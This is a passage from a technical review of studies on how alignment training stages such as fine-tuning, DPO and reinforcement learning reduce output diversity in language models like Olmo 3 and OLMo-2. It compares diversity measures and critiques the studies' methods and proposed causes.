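Kirk and colleagues interpret the small across-input drop as a sign that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the prompt. The across-input drop could also follow from the per-input drop alone. Suppose the average embeddings for two posts have a cosine similarity of 0.25, both before and after training. If per-input dispersion falls from 0.4 to 0.2, each post's summaries lie closer to their average, and the expected similarity between summaries of the two posts rises from 0.15 to 0.20. Across-input dispersion then falls from 0.85 to 0.80, even though the model has not moved towards a common style.

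The study compared RLHF only with supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show how much diversity the fine-tuning had already removed from the base model.

### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues included the base model. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 with seven billion parameters on 15 tasks, among them summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They drew 16 replies per prompt at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95. The 12 trained versions belong to three lineages:

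- The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- The Instruct models answer directly. Their fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model and adds about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including several GPT models.
- The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

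The table gives the change in embedding dispersion at each stage as a percentage of the base model's dispersion, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues cite three earlier studies that attributed the loss of diversity to different training stages. One found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing, another attributed the loss to the reward step in creative tasks, and the third attributed it to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning. The Olmo results suggest that all three could be right about the models they tested. DPO removed little diversity from the Think models, probably because little remained by then, but it removed a lot from the Instruct models.

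Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine when diversity disappears. The best evidence comes from the Instruct models, which started from the fine-tuned Think model. Average dispersion fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 after the Think fine-tuning, then rose to 0.19 after the Instruct fine-tuning. The same method thus lowered diversity with one set of examples and raised it with another. However, the two sets differ in more than the number of sources. The Instruct examples leave out the reasoning, and retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own, as the researchers acknowledge. Both lineages still finished at nearly the same level, 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct.

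The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, DPO raised the Instruct model's dispersion by 21% of the base value, and reinforcement learning then cut it by 37%. On questions about contested values from the PRISM dataset, both lineages kept only 22% of the base model's dispersion.

The RL-Zero models may have kept their diversity largely because training changed them so little. On GSM8K they answered 50 to 61% of problems correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A judge model rated their stories about as good as the base model's, but chose the Think and Instruct stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

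### The size of the loss under five measures

The next table compares the base model with the final Think model, using averages over the tasks. The order-2 effective numbers are approximate and are calculated from dispersion in the same way as the earlier figures for stories, including each reply's zero distance to itself.

| Measure | Base | Think | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.42 | 0.58 | +36% |
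| NLI score (without programs) | 1.03 | 0.93 | −9% |
| Embedding dispersion | 0.32 | 0.12 | −63% |
| Effective number, order 2 | 1.43 | 1.13 | −21% |
| Vendi Score, order 1 | 3.4 | 1.8 | −47% |

The last three rows are calculated from the same embeddings, so their agreement on the direction of change isn't independent evidence. Their percentages differ partly because an effective number can't fall below 1. If all 16 replies had become identical, the order-2 number would have fallen by only 30% and the Vendi Score by 71%. The order-2 number fell by 70% of its largest possible fall and the Vendi Score by 67%, close to the 63% fall in dispersion.

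The three percentages are still not interchangeable. Someone who hears that a model lost 63% of its diversity will probably imagine a drop from ten answers to about four. But at order 2, the base model's 16 replies were already equivalent to only 1.4 wholly distinct ones. That low starting point depends heavily on the embedding model.

EAD rose instead, most of all in the earlier example of story prompts, where it went from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that trained models express the same content in more varied words. Another explanation is that the base model repeated itself within each story. EAD counts repetition within a reply as well as between replies, base models often get stuck in loops at low temperatures, and these replies could run to more than 32,000 tokens. Raising the base model's temperature to 1 increased its EAD on stories to 0.36, which fits this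 explanation. EAD could therefore have risen because training stopped the loops, even if the wording of different stories became more alike.

The NLI score changed least overall. On PRISM, the final Think model scored 1.04, and a score above 1 means the replies contradict each other more than they entail each other. Its replies to contested questions may therefore still take different positions despite their similar embeddings, or they may just be inconsistent. The score can't distinguish the two.

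### Lost errors and narrower correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues also computed dispersion among only the correct replies on six tasks whose answers a program can check. On GSM8K, for example, dispersion over all replies fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the final Instruct model, a loss of 0.094. Among correct replies, it fell from 0.135 to 0.074, a loss of 0.061. About 65% of the loss remains when incorrect replies are excluded.

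The table gives the percentages stated in the paper's text and those implied by its averages for the final Instruct model. IFEval tests whether a reply follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit. MBPP and HumanEval are sets of programming problems.

| Task | Loss remaining among correct replies, as stated | Implied by the averages |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 91% |
| Three mathematics tasks | 57–64% | 60–70% |
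| MBPP | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval | Under 10% | 10% |

The only large discrepancy is for MBPP. The text's figure of 38% equals the share of the loss due to removed errors, as calculated from the averages, so the text may have reported the wrong share. If so, most of the loss on MBPP came from narrowing among correct programs, and HumanEval is the only task where most of the loss came from removed errors.

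The HumanEval figure is unreliable because the base model rarely solved these problems. Its success rate is 18% in one table and 1.6% in another. The base model's average covers only the few problems it solved more than once, as with ModeBench's weaker models.

Overall dispersion can rise even when correct programs become less diverse. An RL-Zero model trained for longer on programming solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems on the first try. Its overall dispersion was slightly higher than the base model's (0.44 against 0.41), but its dispersion among correct programs was lower (0.07 against 0.12).

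Less varied replies also make repeated sampling less useful. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each GSM8K problem, the base model's accuracy rose from 56% to 80%, but the final Think model's rose only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Part of this difference arises because a model at 93% has little room to improve. But on an algebra task, where two models had about the same accuracy, the one with twice the dispersion among its correct replies gained 15 percentage points and the other gained 7.

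Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity among correct answers determines how much a model gains from voting. But the vote counts only final answers, so two different correct solutions to an algebra problem count the same as two identical ones. The spread of wrong answers probably matters more, because scattered errors rarely outvote the right answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy.

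### The same trend in OLMo-2

Khoriaty and colleagues applied their measure to an earlier Olmo generation. It scores replies by how well a base model, Qwen2.5-3B, can predict them from one another. The model takes nine of ten replies to a prompt as context and assigns a probability to the tenth. The reply's surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability, divided by the reply's length in bytes. They average the surprise over 25 random orders of the replies.

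Gibberish is surprising too, so the Decan score multiplies the result by a coherence factor, 2^(−h), where h is the average surprise per byte when the scoring model reads each reply without the others. Decan is measured in bits per byte and can't be converted into an effective number of answers.

They sampled replies from four training stages of OLMo-2-7B at temperature 1, using prompts from NoveltyBench and from AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions. For each prompt, they cut all replies to the same number of bytes.

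| Stage | AlpacaFarm, 150 prompts | NoveltyBench, 39 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Diversity fell at every stage, and supervised fine-tuning accounted for 76% of the total drop on the first set and 63% on the second. Kirk and colleagues measured only what came after supervised fine-tuning, so they would have missed most of a loss like this.

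A low Decan could also mean that each reply is predictable on its own. The curves suggest that this isn't the main reason here, because the later stages consistently score below the base model only from the second reply onwards, when the scoring model has an earlier reply for comparison.

Decan is still a rough measure. On the human-written sets of Tevet and Berant, it separated high from low diversity less accurately than Sentence-BERT in all nine tests. On artificial replies covering several topics, Qwen2.5-3B gave scrambled text a higher score (0.29) than coherent text (0.19). The OLMo-2 result is more convincing because EAD and embeddings showed the same loss of diversity on the same shortened replies.

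### Grammar in two generations of models

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos et al., 2026) applies two ecological indices, Shannon entropy and the Gini-Simpson index, to grammar. The researchers gave language models *New York Times* headlines and the first three words of each article, and had the models write the opening paragraph. A parser then identified each sentence's grammatical constructions and the lexical type of each word. A lexical type is a detailed word class, such as verbs that take a noun phrase as their object. The researchers treated these constructions and lexical types as species when computing the indices.

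One study compared base models released before October 2023 with newer instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and with articles by journalists. The journalists' articles from 2023 and 2025 had nearly the same diversity. Journalists used the most diverse grammatical constructions, and the newer models used the least diverse. The older base models were more diverse than the journalists in lexical types, while the newer models were less diverse.

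The newer models also wrote far fewer short sentences. Sentences of up to 15 tokens made up 1 to 4% of their output, compared with 35 to 39% of the older models' output and about a third of the journalists'.

The study can't establish that alignment caused the loss, although its title suggests it did. It didn't compare any tuned model with that model's base version, and it gave the two groups different prompts. The base models continued the text, while the tuned models were told to act as professional journalists and write one paragraph of two or three sentences. This instruction alone could discourage fragments and short sentences. Each model also wrote only one paragraph per headline, so the indices measure variety across articles. A model that wrote the same paragraph every time it saw a given headline could still score well.

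### Temperature

Studies usually sample all versions of a model at the same temperature, but this can affect each version differently. For example, a base model might give three one-token answers probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, while its tuned version gives them probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%.

| Temperature | Base, effective number of order 2 | Tuned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 1.52 | 48% |
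| 0.6 | 2.84 | 1.13 | 60% |

The lower temperature hardly changes the base model but sharpens the tuned one, so the measured loss of diversity grows. The difference would be small if the tuned model already put almost all its probability on one answer. *LLM Probability Concentration* suggests this is common. It measures a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next steps as a model generates text, and finds that alignment reduces it by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of a reply it can fall from 12 to 1.2. The paper uses this to explain why decoding settings often have little effect on aligned models.

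Karouzos and colleagues tried a second setting, temperature 1 with top-p 0.7, on the base model only. Dispersion differed by 11% between the two settings, which is small compared with the loss during fine-tuning. However, they changed temperature and top-p together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, and it doesn't show how the trained models would respond. Temperature is unlikely to explain the whole loss, since Kirk and colleagues and Khoriaty and colleagues found losses at temperature 1.

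They also argue that length doesn't explain their results, because tasks with longer replies don't consistently have higher dispersion. But they averaged the lengths over all 13 models, so this comparison can't show whether the base and trained models wrote replies of different lengths to the same prompt.

### Chat templates and reasoning

Tuned models usually receive prompts in a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Base models usually get plain text, as they did in the OLMo-2 experiment. Part of a measured loss of diversity may therefore come from the template. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yun and colleagues that attributes some loss of diversity to templates.

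In their own test of format, they made the Think models answer without reasoning by supplying an empty reasoning section. They concluded that this recovers no diversity, so the collapse must lie in the model's weights. Their figures support this on 12 of the 15 tasks, where the final model's average dispersion stayed at 0.12. On the three summary tasks, it rose from 0.11 to 0.24, and for Reddit posts it reached 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the added variety was probably bad writing, but the claim that diversity never recovers is too strong.

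A change in reply format can also shift variety from across replies to within each reply. Suppose a base model answers a political question with one of three views, each a third of the time, while its tuned version always describes all three. Tuning reduces the effective number of answers from three to one, but each reader now sees three views instead of one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) raises this possibility because aligned models tend to write longer replies. It calls variety across samples distributional pluralism and variety within a single reply Overton pluralism. Measures that compare whole replies capture only distributional pluralism.

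### Answers in JSON

Even asking for a particular data format can change which answers models give. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to name a tree, a colour and members of 28 other categories, and to pick any word at all. He sampled four replies per model and prompt at temperature 1, first as a single word and then in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data.

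When the models could pick any word, "serendipity" made up 41% of the plain replies and 64% of those in JSON. Richness, the number of different words, fell 31%, from 52 to 36. The Hill number of order infinity, the inverse of the largest share, fell 36%, from 2.4 to 1.6. Across all 31 prompts, the entropy of the pooled answers fell by 0.20 bits on average, which lowers the effective number of order 1 by about 13%.

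Most of this loss was in the diversity between models. Four plain replies from one model to the same prompt contained about 1.7 different answers on average, and four JSON replies contained 1.6. In JSON, models often switched to the answer that other models already gave. Some switched away from it instead. For example, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in 20 plain replies but did so in all 20 JSON replies.

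XML had nearly the same effect as JSON. YAML and CSV had no reliable effect across the whole set of prompts, and putting the answer in square brackets increased diversity. Forcing valid JSON during sampling added little to the effect of asking for it. Parikh suspects that training models to use software tools is the main cause, because that training relies heavily on JSON and XML. However, he did not compare base models with their tuned versions, and he used only one wording for each format.

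The average effect is much smaller than the losses in the Olmo 3 study, which measured something different. The effect is still large enough to matter when researchers compare models that answered in different formats, or use JSON answers to estimate how diverse an assistant's chat responses are.

### Proposed causes

One explanation starts from the objective of RLHF, which rewards highly rated replies but penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model. The model with reply probabilities π maximizes

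average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution gives each reply y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is its reward. Kirk and colleagues used a β of 0.05. At that value, a reply that scores 0.1 higher than another gains a factor of about 7 in relative probability, and one that scores 0.25 higher gains a factor of about 148. Small differences in reward can therefore concentrate a model on a few replies even if training works perfectly. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by GX-Chen and colleagues that describes such objectives as aiming at a single peak by construction.

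The formula also predicts that a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference and so preserves more of its diversity. Kirk and colleagues instead found that raising β lowered both per-input diversity and performance, so actual training evidently doesn't always match the ideal solution.

A second explanation is typicality bias, the tendency of people who compare replies to prefer familiar text. Khoriaty and colleagues cite it as their reason for predicting a loss of diversity at DPO. Its effect follows from the same formula. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of α × ln π_ref(y), which is higher for replies that are more likely under the reference model. The solution then contains π_ref raised to the power 1 + α/β, which has the same effect on the reply probabilities as lowering the temperature. If α equals β, the probabilities are squared and rescaled. Three equally good answers with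 shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would keep those shares without the bonus, but with it they end up with 66%, 24% and 11%, and their effective number of order 2 falls from 2.63 to 2.

Both explanations concern training on preferences or rewards, but in OLMo-2 and the Think models most of the diversity loss came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples. If two similar teachers wrote all the examples, a model that learns perfectly will produce outputs only as diverse as theirs. The collision ratio would show no collapse relative to the training data, even though the model has collapsed relative to the base model.

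Diversity after alignment training depends on the training method as well as the data. *PLURAL* (2026) trained models to reflect the values of different countries and measured how far apart the resulting models were. Models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) kept about 18% of the real variation between countries, compared with 30% for supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect diversity differently, depending on whether one measures it in next-token predictions or in whole outputs.

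The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 had no KL penalty, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this let the Think model recover some diversity. The evidence is thin, since the Instruct model lost diversity under the same method. Their advice to use examples from many teachers has better support, but it has not been tested directly either. A direct test would fine-tune copies of one base model on answers to the same prompts from different numbers of teachers.
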